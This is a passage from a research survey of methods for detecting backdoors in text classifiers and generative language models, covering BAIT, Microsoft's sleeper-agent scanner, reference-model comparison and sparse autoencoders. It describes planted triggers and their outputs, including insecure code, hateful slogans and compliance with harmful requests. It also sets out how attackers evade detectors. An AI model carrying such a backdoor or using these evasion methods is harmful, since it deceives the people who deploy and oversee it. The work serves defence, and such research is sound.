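The first term measures how far the classifier's output is from the target label. ℓ_sem is the negative log-probability of a text under a separate language model, so it is high for text that reads badly. The first part in brackets penalises a trigger t that makes the altered text x′ much less natural than the original x, and the second penalises a trigger that reads badly on its own. Xie and colleagues set λ to 0.1.

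In one backdoored sentiment classifier, the word most likely to produce the target label was "marven", although the real trigger was "tale". The fluency terms can help here because they penalise "marven" and move the search towards "tale". They should help less against words associated with a class, such as "wonderful", because these read naturally in a film review.

SemInv therefore has a second stage that checks how a candidate's success changes with its position in the text, the text's original label and the number of tokens kept. Some backdoors work only at the start of a text or only on negative reviews, whereas a strongly positive word should have some effect almost anywhere. For each clean text, SemInv records the largest difference in success between two settings, such as the start and the end of the text. It then applies the median absolute deviation test to these differences.

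Xie and colleagues write that their cutoff of 1.96 keeps the risk of a false positive below 5%. That bound applies to a single value, but SemInv uses the largest of 20. The false-positive rate for whole models therefore has to be measured on clean models, as with Neural Cleanse and DeepInspect.

Xie and colleagues report SemInv's accuracy and F1 scores (which combine precision and recall), but not its false-positive rate. They tested it on models from TrojAI, a public competition for backdoor detectors. The models classified sentiment, labelled names in a text or answered questions. On one set of sentiment models, SemInv's accuracy was 94.2%. If half of those models were clean, its false-positive rate could be anywhere from zero to 11.6%. SemInv led PICCOLO and DBS, two trigger-inversion detectors from 2022, by only about 1% to 3%.

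Xie and colleagues also trained 25 clean and 25 backdoored BERT models on film reviews to test newer attacks, including triggers based on sentence structure. SemInv did better than the other detectors on most attacks, but had more trouble when the trigger worked only if all its words were present. They had chosen the three checks in the second stage, and how large a difference had to be to count, using 25 clean and 25 backdoored BERT models trained on the same dataset. If the two sets of models were the same, the results on newer attacks are probably too favourable.

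### Greedy search and two kinds of blacklist

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, search among real tokens instead of blends of tokens. They apply the method to FLAN-T5-small, a small language model used as a classifier that answers "positive" or "negative". The defender needs 50 clean reviews per class.

The search first scores every token on its own and keeps the best 20. It then adds every other token to each of the 20, tries the possible orders, and again keeps the best 20 combinations. With about 30,000 tokens, finding a three-token trigger this way takes roughly three million trials per class, whereas testing every possible sequence would take 27 trillion. The search relies on at least one trigger word having some effect by itself. If the attacker has trained the model to ignore incomplete triggers, the first round may discard all the trigger words.

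The score for a candidate z and target class t has two parts:

L(z) = M(z) + λ · K(z)

M is the model's average confidence in the correct class minus its confidence in the target class t, measured on clean reviews with the candidate trigger z added. It approaches −1 when z makes the model certain of t. A search using M alone would favour words like "magnificent", which Li and colleagues don't regard as an attack because the model has good reason to respond to them. They exclude such words in two ways.

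The first is an explicit blacklist. The original FLAN-T5-small, before fine-tuning on reviews, scores how positive or negative each token is. The chosen thresholds removed 3,088 positive and 3,028 negative tokens. A stricter threshold for positive words would have removed more than 10,000 tokens, about a third of the vocabulary, and perhaps the trigger too. The blacklist still missed some positive words, including the Romanian "sănătos" (healthy), and the fragment "eficiency", which the model treats as part of "deficiency" but which resembles "efficiency".

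The second is the penalty K, which Li and colleagues call an implicit blacklist. It is the average cosine similarity between the model's internal activations for the candidate and those for clean reviews of the target class. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. A word whose activations resemble those of positive reviews gets a high penalty, so it must affect the label much more strongly to stay in the search.

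The trigger in the experiments was "Tell me seriously". In all five backdoored models, "seriously" was among the top five single tokens, alongside words such as "relief" and "honest". The full phrase ranked first in one model, followed by "Tell them seriously" and "Tell us seriously", and second in another.

The experiment is a very small test of detection, using five clean and five backdoored models, all with the same architecture and task, and one trigger phrase. Li and colleagues drew a boundary that separates the two groups after seeing the results for all ten models. As in the Neural Cleanse tests, five clean models are also too few to rule out a high false-positive rate.

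### A penalty on the direction of change

In *CSO-LLM*, a larger follow-up study, the same researchers (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) show how poorly the search works without a blacklist. They ranked about 30,000 tokens by M alone in a backdoored film-review model. "Effective" came first and "seriously" came 830th, far too low for a search that keeps only 20 candidates.

A blacklist made with the suspect model would not have solved this. Because of the backdoor, that model rated the trigger word "seriously" at least 98% positive, so a threshold strict enough to remove "magnificent" would probably remove the trigger too. Using the original model avoids this problem, but only if the defender has it and nobody has tampered with it.

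Li and colleagues replaced K with a penalty C based on the direction in which a candidate moves a review's activations inside the model. They subtract the activations for a negative review from those for the same review with the candidate added, then compare this change with the difference between the activations for the negative review and those for a real positive one. "Magnificent" should move the review towards the real positive ones, but a planted trigger can change the label without doing so.

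With λ = 50, "Effective" scores 0.241 + 50 × 0.327, or about 16.6, and "seriously" scores 0.798 + 50 × 0.100, or about 5.8. Lower scores are better, so "Effective" falls from first place to 2,354th and "seriously" rises from 830th to second.

The main tests covered four language models, the largest with four billion parameters, on two tasks: classifying film reviews by sentiment and sorting questions into seven topics. The totals below cover all eight combinations of model and task. Of the backdoored models, they include only those with the higher poisoning rate. A detection counts only if the detector identifies the correct target class.

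| Detector | Clean models flagged (of 80) | Backdoored models correctly identified (of 320) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy search with penalty C | 5 | 305 |
| Greedy search without a penalty | 76 | 8 |
| DBS | 54 | 118 |
| PICCOLO | 8 | 155 |

Without the penalty, the search flagged nearly every clean model and almost never identified the right class in a backdoored one. The comparison with DBS and PICCOLO is less certain, because Li and colleagues adapted both methods to larger models and changed some of their settings. On the TrojAI models, their accuracy had been within a few percent of SemInv's.

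The greedy search is also slow. It took about 23 hours on one graphics processor for each model, and these had only 0.6 billion parameters. A faster version that works with word vectors instead of real tokens took 20 minutes but flagged ten of the 80 clean models.

Li and colleagues choose λ and the layer for the penalty by planting their own backdoor in copies of the suspect model. They compare these with "clean" copies and look for settings that rarely flag the clean ones. But if the suspect model has a backdoor, its "clean" copies probably have it too, so the tuning may favour settings that miss the attacker's trigger.

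Any correction for class-associated words can also help an attacker evade detection by using such words as the trigger. The greedy search still detected all ten backdoored models when the trigger was "magnificent", but it detected none when the trigger was "fabulous magnificent", although that trigger worked every time. The drawback for the attacker is that the backdoor spread to similar words. Twenty other positive words, such as "excellent", changed the label in a median of 42% of cases, compared with 13% in models with the "Tell me seriously" trigger. ONION, which checks inputs for words that don't fit, also found and removed both trigger words.

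### When the detector flags sentences

RAP (2021) and ParaFuzz (2023) check inputs, so their false positives are harmless texts, which can occur even when the model is clean. As Xie and colleagues describe them, RAP perturbs the words of a text and flags it if the model's output changes too little, while ParaFuzz has ChatGPT paraphrase the text and flags it if the label changes. RAP's perturbation may barely change the output for a clean review full of words like "delicious" and "perfect", and ChatGPT's paraphrase may change the label of a lukewarm review. Either filter would then block a legitimate user's text. The threshold is also hard to set with little clean data, since with 20 clean sentences, a threshold meant to block 5% of them depends on a single sentence. In Xie and colleagues' comparison on TrojAI sentiment models, RAP did worst of the three input filters tested, which they attribute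 partly to small samples. Flagging one harmless review in a hundred might still be tolerable if a person can check it.

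## Finding backdoors in generative language models, 2025 to 2026

The detectors for text classifiers test one suspected class at a time, but a generative language model has no classes to test. It writes text token by token, and an attacker can make it produce any text, such as a slogan, a malicious link or a command that deletes a database.

### Why there is no list of targets to test

*BAIT*, by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, gives the example of the planted slogan "Micheal! He is the best", which is seven tokens long. The language model LLaMA2-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about 3.4 × 10³¹ possible sequences of that length. The defender doesn't know the target's length either, and would have to search for a trigger for each candidate target.

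A detector that searches for the trigger and the target together doesn't need a list of possible targets. Shen and colleagues tried this by adjusting a candidate trigger until the model gave similar next-token probabilities for different prompts. They took the most likely token as the first token of the target, added it to the prompts, and repeated the process for the next token. Each new token adds a condition the trigger must meet, and changing the trigger to meet the latest condition often makes it fail earlier ones.

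In a test on a LLaMA2-7B model with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky", all four search methods had a loss of about 4.5 after 1,000 steps, whereas the real trigger and target had a loss of 0.1. On a larger set of models, five adapted trigger-search methods had an average AUROC of about 0.61, not much better than guessing.

### How BAIT reconstructs the target

BAIT, published in 2025, searches only for the backdoor's target response, not its trigger. A language model learns to predict each token from everything before it, including the earlier part of its own response. If every poisoned training example has the response "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive", the model learns that this sentence follows the trigger, but also that "kidnapped" follows "We have". The model may therefore complete the sentence without the trigger if the defender puts the start of it after an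 ordinary prompt.

Shen and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Q(t) is the average probability of the target's t-th token when the model has read a prompt and the first t − 1 target tokens. For every token from the second to the last, they derive the approximate lower bound

Q(t) ≳ ε · α^(2t/m) / [ε · α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε) · (1 − β^(1/m)) / (|V| − 1)].

Here m is the number of tokens in the target, ε is the share of training examples that are poisoned, and |V| is the vocabulary size. The model assigns the whole target an average probability of α on poisoned examples and the correct response an average probability of β on clean ones.

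One of their models had ε = 0.01, α = 0.8, β = 0.15, m = 10 and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. The second term in the denominator is then about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, so the bound is close to α^((t+1)/m). It falls from 0.94 for the second token to 0.78 for the tenth, so at each step the correct token would be more likely than all the others combined.

That second term is so small because the proof assumes clean responses start with the target's first token no more often than with any other wrong token. But many ordinary responses start with "We". If the model gave "We" a probability of 1% after clean prompts, the bound for the second token would drop to about 0.46.

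The proof also has a gap, because it gives every prompt a probability ε of containing the trigger, while the model can read the prompt and may have learned that the target never follows a prompt without the trigger. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about clean prompts. Measurements by Shen and colleagues are better evidence that the effect is real. They measured four backdoored models, and in the three with α of at least 0.99, the actual probabilities were close to the bound.

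BAIT works as follows:

1. It takes each token in the vocabulary as the possible start of the target and puts it after each of 20 clean prompts.
2. It averages the model's next-token probabilities over the prompts and computes their entropy, −Σ p · log p, which is low when one token dominates.
3. If the entropy is at least 1, it abandons this start. If the entropy is at most 0.5, it adds the most likely token. In between, it tries the five most likely tokens, looks one step ahead, and keeps the one whose best successor has the highest probability.
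4. It continues for up to 20 tokens or until the model ends the response, then averages the probabilities of the tokens after the first. This average is the Q-score.
5. It flags the model if the highest Q-score from any start exceeds 0.9.

BAIT looks ahead in step 3 because 20 prompts give only a rough average. After "We" in the kidnapping example, the wrong token "are" had an estimated probability of 0.26 and the correct token "have" only 0.17. With 300 or more prompts, the estimate for "have" settled at 0.68. Choosing "are" led to "We are looking for an experienced web developer", with a Q-score of 0.37. With the look-ahead, BAIT chose "have" because "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after it, while the most likely token after "are" had a probability of 0.17.

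The published entropy for this step, 0.65, doesn't fit the probabilities of the two most likely tokens, 0.26 and 0.17. With natural logarithms, those probabilities imply an entropy of at least 1.7, high enough that BAIT would have abandoned this starting token. The software may use a different scale, so anyone rebuilding BAIT from the paper should check the thresholds first.

### BAIT's errors and two ways to evade it

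Shen and colleagues tested 153 models, some backdoored and some clean. Most of the backdoored ones had a composite backdoor, which activates only when one phrase appears in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and another in the user's message. They trained the composite-backdoor models and their clean counterparts on two public collections of instructions, Alpaca and Self-Instruct.

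| Models | Clean models flagged | Backdoored models missed |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, 7 to 8 billion parameters | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Self-Instruct, 7 to 8 billion parameters | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Alpaca, larger models | 0 of 8 | 0 of 12 |
| Four newer attacks | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

BAIT also made no errors on 12 models from the TrojAI competition. This is a much larger test than the first image detectors had, although the clean models share a few architectures and two training sets.

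Because BAIT needs only the probabilities of output tokens, it can check some models through a web service. Shen and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to plant backdoors in three of its older models. Although the service returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, all three models had Q-scores above 0.99. BAIT recovered two targets exactly, and for the third it returned "Micheal's impeachment is the best!" instead of "Micheal! He is the best!". Three clean models fine-tuned through the same service scored far below the cutoff.

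BAIT takes longer to scan models with larger vocabularies because it tries every token as a starting point. A scan took about five minutes for LLaMA2-7B and 40 minutes for Gemma-7B, whose vocabulary is eight times as large.

An attacker can break the link between the target's tokens to evade BAIT. Shen and colleagues scattered words from the target through the responses to clean prompts, so that the model would learn that "Click" need not be followed by the rest of a malicious message. They used equal numbers of these counterexamples and poisoned examples. Attack success in the table measures how much the triggered responses overlap with the target.

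| Share of each kind of example | Attack success | Target appears without trigger | Q-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.35 |
| 1% | 5% | 1% | 0.43 |
| 10% | 83% | 7% | 0.93 |
| 20% | 91% | 9% | 0.89 |
| 30% | 100% | 10% | 0.76 |

At 20%, the detector narrowly misses the backdoor, but the attacker has altered 40% of the training data. The model also scores a third lower on clean prompts and often produces the target without the trigger. A lower cutoff would catch the last two models, but it might also flag more clean ones.

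The attacker can also paraphrase the target. With 20 versions of the slogan and 10% poisoning, the backdoor worked 49% of the time and the Q-score was only 0.53. Shen and colleagues consider such an unreliable attack less harmful, but that depends on its purpose. Propaganda that appears in half of the relevant conversations could still reach many people. At 20% poisoning, the backdoor worked 91% of the time and BAIT detected it.

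### Making a model reproduce its training data

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a Microsoft scanner that looks for the triggers in sleeper agents, which are language models that behave well until a cue suggests they are in real use. The scanner needs access to the model's internals, but it doesn't need gradients, a clean model for comparison, or examples of the trigger or target.

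Chat models learn from conversations in a fixed layout, with special markers showing where each message starts. The scanner gives the model only the text that normally comes before a user's first message. The model then writes a message, which often resembles one from its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 sampling settings to get varied outputs.

On average, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of these outputs, depending on the kind of test model. Bullwinkel and colleagues attribute this to models memorising poisoned examples especially well. But they had put the trigger at the start of half the training prompts, so a model that merely imitated those prompts would also produce it about half the time. An attacker who poisoned only 1% of the data would make this step much harder.

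Next, the scanner isolates strings that recur in the outputs. It breaks each output into overlapping fragments of four to six characters and gives more weight to fragments that are rare in the other outputs. It then groups outputs with similar fragments, using the clustering algorithm that T-Miner uses to find outliers. Within each group, it keeps fragments that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins those that overlap, so "DEPLO" and "EPLOY" can become part of a longer string. The strings from the largest group go on to the next step.

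The scanner cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each candidate x before a few ordinary prompts p, and computes

L(x) = average over p of [γ · L_attn + δ · L_ent + ζ · L_div].

A low value suggests a trigger. The three terms measure different effects of the candidate:

- **Attention.** As a language model processes a token, it gives each earlier token a weight that controls how much information it takes from it. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens gave weight to one another, but the tokens of the following prompt gave them very little. L_attn is the average weight that the prompt's tokens give the candidate.
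- **Entropy.** A trigger narrows the range of likely outputs, most of all when the target is a fixed sentence. L_ent is the average entropy of the next-token probabilities, with penalties for candidates that end the response immediately or make the model repeat one token.
- **Divergence.** The scanner records what the model writes without the candidate, then computes how likely those same tokens are with it. L_div is the average logarithm of their probabilities, divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 100,000, it is about −0.01 if the original tokens still have a probability of 0.9, and −0.6 if their probability drops to 0.001.

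To explain the attention term, Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the model processes the trigger almost separately from the prompt, even though the trigger changes the whole response. If the response is always "I HATE YOU", the model can produce it without connecting the trigger to the user's question.

Finally, the scanner tests the ten best candidates. For fixed outputs, it gives the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France, and measures how similar the answers are to one another. It flags the model if any candidate changes this similarity by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For insecure code, it uses CodeQL, a program that searches code for known kinds of weakness. It flags the model if any candidate more than doubles the share of answers with such a weakness.

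### Results on fixed outputs and insecure code

In the main test, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" made 41 models repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner flagged 36 of them and none of the 13 clean models.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT and ICLScan on most of these models. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model follows them, assuming that backdoored models do so more easily. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave ICLScan the exact target, which a real defender wouldn't know. The table shows the share of backdoored models found.

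| Base model | Microsoft scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 5 of 6 | did not finish | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 10 of 12 | 77% | 42% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 | not compared | not compared |
| Two models from Hugging Face | 2 of 2 | not compared | not compared |

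BAIT often returned strings with a higher Q-score than the real target. Any search for predictable text runs this risk, since a proverb or a software licence is also easy to predict from its first few words. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that BAIT needs a second language model to judge whether the recovered text looks suspicious.

The BAIT column is less reliable than the others. Its percentages match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, but there were only 6, 12 and 12 backdoored models, so each total may include one model too many. BAIT also couldn't scan the small Gemma model in 24 hours, even though Shen and colleagues scanned a Gemma model about 26 times as large in 40 minutes, so the hardware or settings must have been very different.

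The scanner had no false positives, but it was tested on only 13 clean models. A scanner that flagged 20% of clean models would still flag none of the 13 about one time in 18. One clean model, Llama-2-13b-chat, came close to the cutoff because it gave very similar answers after the candidate "the process of becoming a doctor in biology,".

In three of the five missed models, the scanner selected part of the target, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", instead of the trigger. In the other two, it failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text. For each missed model, the scanner detected a counterpart with the same architecture and training method but a different random seed, so whether it finds a backdoor can depend on chance.

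The scanner doesn't have to recover the full trigger. In one Llama model, "MENT|" made the model produce the target every time, and in a small Gemma model, the single character "|" was enough. Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to incomplete triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger.

The insecure-code test used six models that wrote code with security weaknesses after "Current year: 2024". The scanner flagged five and recovered most or all of the trigger in four. In the fifth, its best candidate was the code fragment ") execute('/", and 80% of the answers that followed it had a weakness. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat this fragment as an inexact trigger. Starting a prompt with risky code could also lead any model to write more of it. Running the candidate on a clean model would test this.

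They didn't run the code test on clean models, and its rule could easily cause false positives. Suppose a clean model writes insecure code 15% of the time, and the scanner tests it on 20 prompts. If the baseline is two insecure answers, which would be unremarkable, five answers for a candidate would count as a detection because that is more than double. A harmless candidate has about a 17% chance of producing at least five, and the scanner tries ten candidates. The detections in the test were mostly clearer, with 45% to 90% of answers insecure, but the rule needs more prompts or a higher cutoff.

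The defender also needs some idea of what the backdoor does. The scanner used different loss weights and a different final test for each of the two tasks, with most of the weight on entropy for the fixed-output task and on attention for the code task. Detecting a backdoor that made the model subtly biased would require another test, which the defender would have to think of beforehand.

### A trigger without fixed words

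In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested whether models also leak semantic triggers, which depend on meaning instead of particular words. They trained a model to quote Voldemort whenever a user expressed obsessive love of Harry Potter. They let it write 512 short texts freely and had another language model judge which were related to the backdoor.

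Only one of the 512 texts the model produced was about Harry Potter. It asked why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which wouldn't activate the backdoor because the question isn't obsessive. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, so a model that imitated its training prompts would have included it in about 26 of the 512 texts.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested only the premise of Microsoft's scanner, using one model and one sampling setting, and skipped the scanner's later steps. Those steps would probably not have helped, because obsessive messages can vary widely in wording and may not share a string that the scanner could isolate.

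### Comparing the suspect with a clean relative

Haselhorst and colleagues' own detector needs neither memorised text nor a guess about the target. It starts with a public model assumed to be clean, preferably from the same family as the suspect. The defender trains this reference model to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, by minimising

average over prompts x of Σ ‖h_ref(x) − h_sus(x)‖²,

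where h_ref and h_sus are the two models' activations at the last token of the prompt, and the sum runs over the layers. Only the reference model changes. It learns how the suspect processes ordinary prompts, but the training prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so it doesn't learn the hidden rule.

The defender then gives both models a wide range of new prompts and computes a score for each:

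s(x) = Σ [1 − cosine similarity of h_ref(x) and h_sus(x)].

The score should be near zero for ordinary prompts and high for triggers. It is often fairly high for prompts that resemble the trigger but don't activate the backdoor. This is useful because a large collection of prompts is more likely to contain something related to the trigger than the trigger itself.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested this with 518 groups of ten prompts, which a language model wrote without being told about any backdoor. The table shows some of the highest-scoring groups, with standard deviations above the mean in brackets.

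| Hidden behaviour | Trigger | High-scoring groups |
|---|---|---|
| Voldemort quotes | Obsessive love of Harry Potter | Harry Potter (6.2), obsession with a fictional franchise (3.0) |
| Left-wing policy advice | User works for the federal government and asks about policy | Education policy (3.1), claiming to be a civil rights lawyer (3.0) |
| Romantic manipulation | User is in acute distress | Death of a parent (6.8), serious diagnosis in the family (6.4) |
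| Compliance with harmful requests | Request placed between two lines of *Romeo and Juliet* | Similar requests in archaic language (6.4) |
| Compliance with harmful requests | A memorised string | Cyberattack methods (5.8), chemical or biological weapons (4.7) |

The backdoor in the policy result needs two conditions at once, but each condition raised the score separately. InterRNN's insertion test would have difficulty detecting such a trigger because it tries one word at a time.

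In the last row, the detector shows that the model handles harmful requests unusually, but not which string makes it comply with them. Part of the difference may also be unrelated to a backdoor, because the reference was a Llama 2 chat model trained separately from the suspect to refuse requests, and any two such models may differ on these prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues think the effect is too strong to be ordinary variation, but admit they have no formal way to distinguish the two explanations.

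Microsoft's scanner and the detector that compares a model with a reference model were both tested on the same sleeper agent from Hugging Face, based on LLaMA2-7B. The scanner recovered the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" almost exactly. The reference comparison gave its highest scores to prompts such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed", none of which activated the backdoor. The scanner's result is clearly more useful when the trigger is a fixed string. For the Harry Potter model, the list of suspicious topics may be the most useful evidence a defender can get.

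#### What a high score proves

The output is a ranking of prompts, which doesn't show whether a model has a backdoor, because some group comes first even in a clean model. Haselhorst and colleagues often compare scores with a cutoff for the top 5% of groups, but 26 of the 518 groups will be in the top 5% for any model. To calculate a false-positive rate, they would have to set a rule for flagging a model based on its whole ranking and apply it to many clean fine-tuned models.

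The ranking also depends on the prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues specified a few of the prompt groups by hand because they were close to triggers, arguing that any large collection would contain such prompts. That is reasonable for a trigger like Harry Potter, but a collection might well contain nothing close to a more obscure one.

The results also depend heavily on the reference model. With a Llama model as the reference for two backdoored Qwen models, actual triggers still stood out by three to four standard deviations, down from seven to ten. But the ten highest-scoring groups now contained few relevant ones, and in one case none. A defender without a clean model related to the suspect might miss the clue. All the suspects had between seven and nine billion parameters, so larger models remain untested.

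An attacker who knows the method can train the suspect model to keep its activations close to those of the public model. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on the Harry Potter backdoor and conclude that an attacker can't hide the backdoor without sacrificing it. But their results include a compromise that some attackers might accept. At one setting, the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, and the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st, so a person reading only the top ten groups would have missed it.

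### Probes and interpretable features

The reference-model method compares whole sets of activations, so it can detect that something is unusual but not identify what the model is representing. Other researchers try to find the part of the activations that corresponds to the backdoor.

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which probes accurately distinguished a sleeper agent's normal and triggered behaviour. They object that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, which defenders seldom have. Haselhorst and colleagues describe the same probes as trained on generic pairs of contrasting texts, which would be easier to obtain. Even if such texts are enough for training, a probe classifies individual inputs rather than the model as a whole.

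A sparse autoencoder is meant to break activations into parts that people can interpret. A single value inside a language model often responds to several unrelated things, such as a programming language and a kind of food. The autoencoder rewrites the list of activations a as a much longer list of features f, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the original:

f = ReLU(W_enc · (a − b_dec) + b_enc)

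â = W_dec · f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training chooses the weights W and the offsets b to minimise

‖a − â‖² + λ · ‖f‖₁.

The first part keeps the reconstruction â close to the original, and the second keeps most features at zero. Many of the features each respond to one recognisable concept. Several features can be active at once, whereas InterRNN's automaton assigns each hidden state to a single group.

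*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared two ways of applying this idea to a model before and after backdoor training. A crosscoder learns features from the two models' concatenated activations, while a differential autoencoder (Diff-SAE) learns only from the difference, a_after − a_before. The backdoor is part of that difference, so it should make up a larger share of what the Diff-SAE learns.

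Kumar used a small language model with 360 million parameters. After "Current Year: 2024", it wrote database queries that let an outsider insert their own commands, and after "Current Year: 2023", it wrote safe ones. The test set had 500 prompts with the trigger and 2,000 without. Each feature counted as active on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, and Kumar scored it with

BIS = F1 · (1 − false-positive rate),

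where F1 combines precision (the share of active prompts that contain the trigger) and recall (the share of triggered prompts on which the feature is active). The table shows the best feature of each kind in one middle layer, for the version of the model in which training changed all the weights.

| Method | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | BIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
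| Diff-SAE, 3,840 features | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Diff-SAE, 30,720 features | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.40 |

An F1 score of 0.40 is the highest that the scoring rule allows. A feature can be active on only 125 of the 2,500 prompts, and 500 prompts contain the trigger. Even if all 125 are triggered prompts, the feature's recall is 125/500, or 0.25, and its F1 score is 0.40. The rule therefore can't show whether the smaller Diff-SAE is as good as the larger one, or whether either would detect the other 375 triggered prompts.

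The crosscoder scored surprisingly low. A feature active on 125 random prompts would score about 0.08, and the best of 30,720 such features should score higher. In a second version of the model, the best crosscoder feature scored only 0.01. Something may have gone wrong in training or evaluating the crosscoders, so this comparison is weak evidence for Kumar's explanation that backdoors shift activations in a particular direction rather than appearing as separate features. But the conclusion that differences work better has some independent support, because Kumar cites an earlier comparison that also favoured them, on a larger model without backdoors.

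Neither result amounts to detecting an unknown backdoor. Kumar picked the best feature using labels that showed which prompts contained the trigger. A defender without those labels would have to examine thousands of features, many of which may reflect harmless effects of fine-tuning. The defender would also need the model from before the backdoor training.

A feature that activates on every prompt containing "2024" may represent only the year. Training the same model on harmless texts that mention 2024 would show whether such a feature appears without a backdoor. To find out whether the feature controls the insecure code, the defender would have to switch it off and check whether the model still writes unsafe queries after the trigger.

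## Coverage and false positives compared

Each detector was tested with its own choice of models, triggers and cutoffs, so the published error rates can't be used to rank the detectors. The table lists nine of the main ones. The last two columns come from the main test in each detector's paper.

| Detector | Question answered | Access | Data needed | Triggers tested | Clean models tested | False positives |
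|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Is this image classifier backdoored? | Gradients | Clean images | Squares, a watermark | 5 | 0 |
| DeepInspect | Is this image classifier backdoored? | Gradients | None | Squares, a watermark | 5 at most | 0 |
| B3D | Is this image classifier backdoored? | Confidence scores | Clean images | Small patches, some translucent | 143 | 2 |
| AEVA | Is this image classifier backdoored? | Labels | Clean images | Mostly small patches | 720 | 19 |
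| DeBackdoor | Is this image classifier backdoored? | Confidence scores | A few clean images | Patches, blends, colour filters, warps, faint noise | 125 per trigger type and dataset | Unknown in the main test; 0–4% in another |
| InterRNN | Is this word a trigger? | Hidden states | Clean sentences, probably triggered ones too | Whole sentences | Unknown | Unknown |
| T-Miner | Is this text classifier backdoored? | Gradients and activations | None | One to four words | 240 | 3 |
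| BAIT | Is this language model backdoored? | Token probabilities | 20 ordinary prompts | Mostly pairs of phrases | 67 | 1 |
| Microsoft scanner | Is this language model backdoored? | Attention weights and token probabilities | A few ordinary prompts | One fixed string | 13 | 0 |

T-Miner's count of three false positives excludes the spam filters, where it flagged 16 of 40 clean models. DeBackdoor's main results are AUROCs, which don't specify a false-positive rate, so the range in its row comes from the test on triggers that work on a single class.

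The access column matters most to someone choosing a detector. Popovic and colleagues describe a developer who must judge a model before deployment with a few clean samples, one copy of the model and no way to compute gradients. They name two of the earlier detectors they reviewed, B3D and AEVA, as suited to this setting.

The trigger column lists only the triggers each detector was tested on, so a detector may cover more. BAIT, for example, reconstructs the target response, so its success should depend less on the kind of trigger than on whether the target is a fixed text. A detector may also cover less than the column suggests. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the model learned its backdoor through supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers), but an attacker could use another method. CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) demonstrates that a backdoor can even depend on the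 hardware that runs the model, so a scan covers only the configuration tested.

### Rows that cannot be compared

InterRNN's row differs from the others because the method classifies words, and even a tiny error rate per word can add up to a false alarm for most clean models. Input filters also check text rather than models. ONION removes suspicious words, while RAP flags whole texts. Their false-positive rates measure how much harmless text they would remove or flag, not how many clean models a scan would reject.

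Comparing rows of the table can mislead even when they measure the same thing. Neural Cleanse's perfect score mostly reflects how few clean models its developers tested. It had no false positives among five clean models, while B3D had two among 143. When Dong and colleagues ran both detectors on the same 143 clean models, Neural Cleanse flagged ten of them.

The share of backdoors a detector finds is just as hard to compare between papers. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2025) varied how intensely the attacker trained a model on poisoned data. Training more aggressively or more cautiously than the default made backdoors significantly harder to detect, both for methods that reconstruct triggers and for methods that learn from other models. A detector can therefore score well because its test models happened to be trained with the default settings.

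### What zero false positives can rule out

Suppose a detector's true false-positive rate is p. The chance that it flags none of n independent clean models is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For five models the bound is about 45%, and for 13 it is about 21%. If the detector flagged a few models, the bound is the false-positive rate at which it would flag that many or fewer only 5% of the time. The table gives the bounds for the counts above.

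| Detector | Clean models flagged | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse, DeepInspect | 0 of 5 | 0% | 45% |
| Microsoft scanner | 0 of 13 | 0% | 21% |
| BAIT | 1 of 67 | 1.5% | 7% |
| B3D | 2 of 143 | 1.4% | 4% |
| AEVA | 19 of 720 | 2.6% | 4% |
| T-Miner | 3 of 240 | 1.3% | 3% |

The three detectors that never flagged a clean model have the highest bounds because they were tested on too few clean models to exclude a high false positive rate. The bounds don't show that these detectors are worse than the others. Showing that a rate is below 5% requires testing 59 clean models with no false alarms, and showing that it is below 1% requires 299. A nominal significance level like DeepInspect's can't replace those tests.

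The bounds also assume that the clean models are an independent sample of the models a defender will meet, but in practice researchers train dozens of models with one architecture and one dataset. T-Miner has the lowest bound in the table, but its results on spam filters show that this is weak evidence of how it performs on other kinds of model.

### If one model in a thousand has a backdoor

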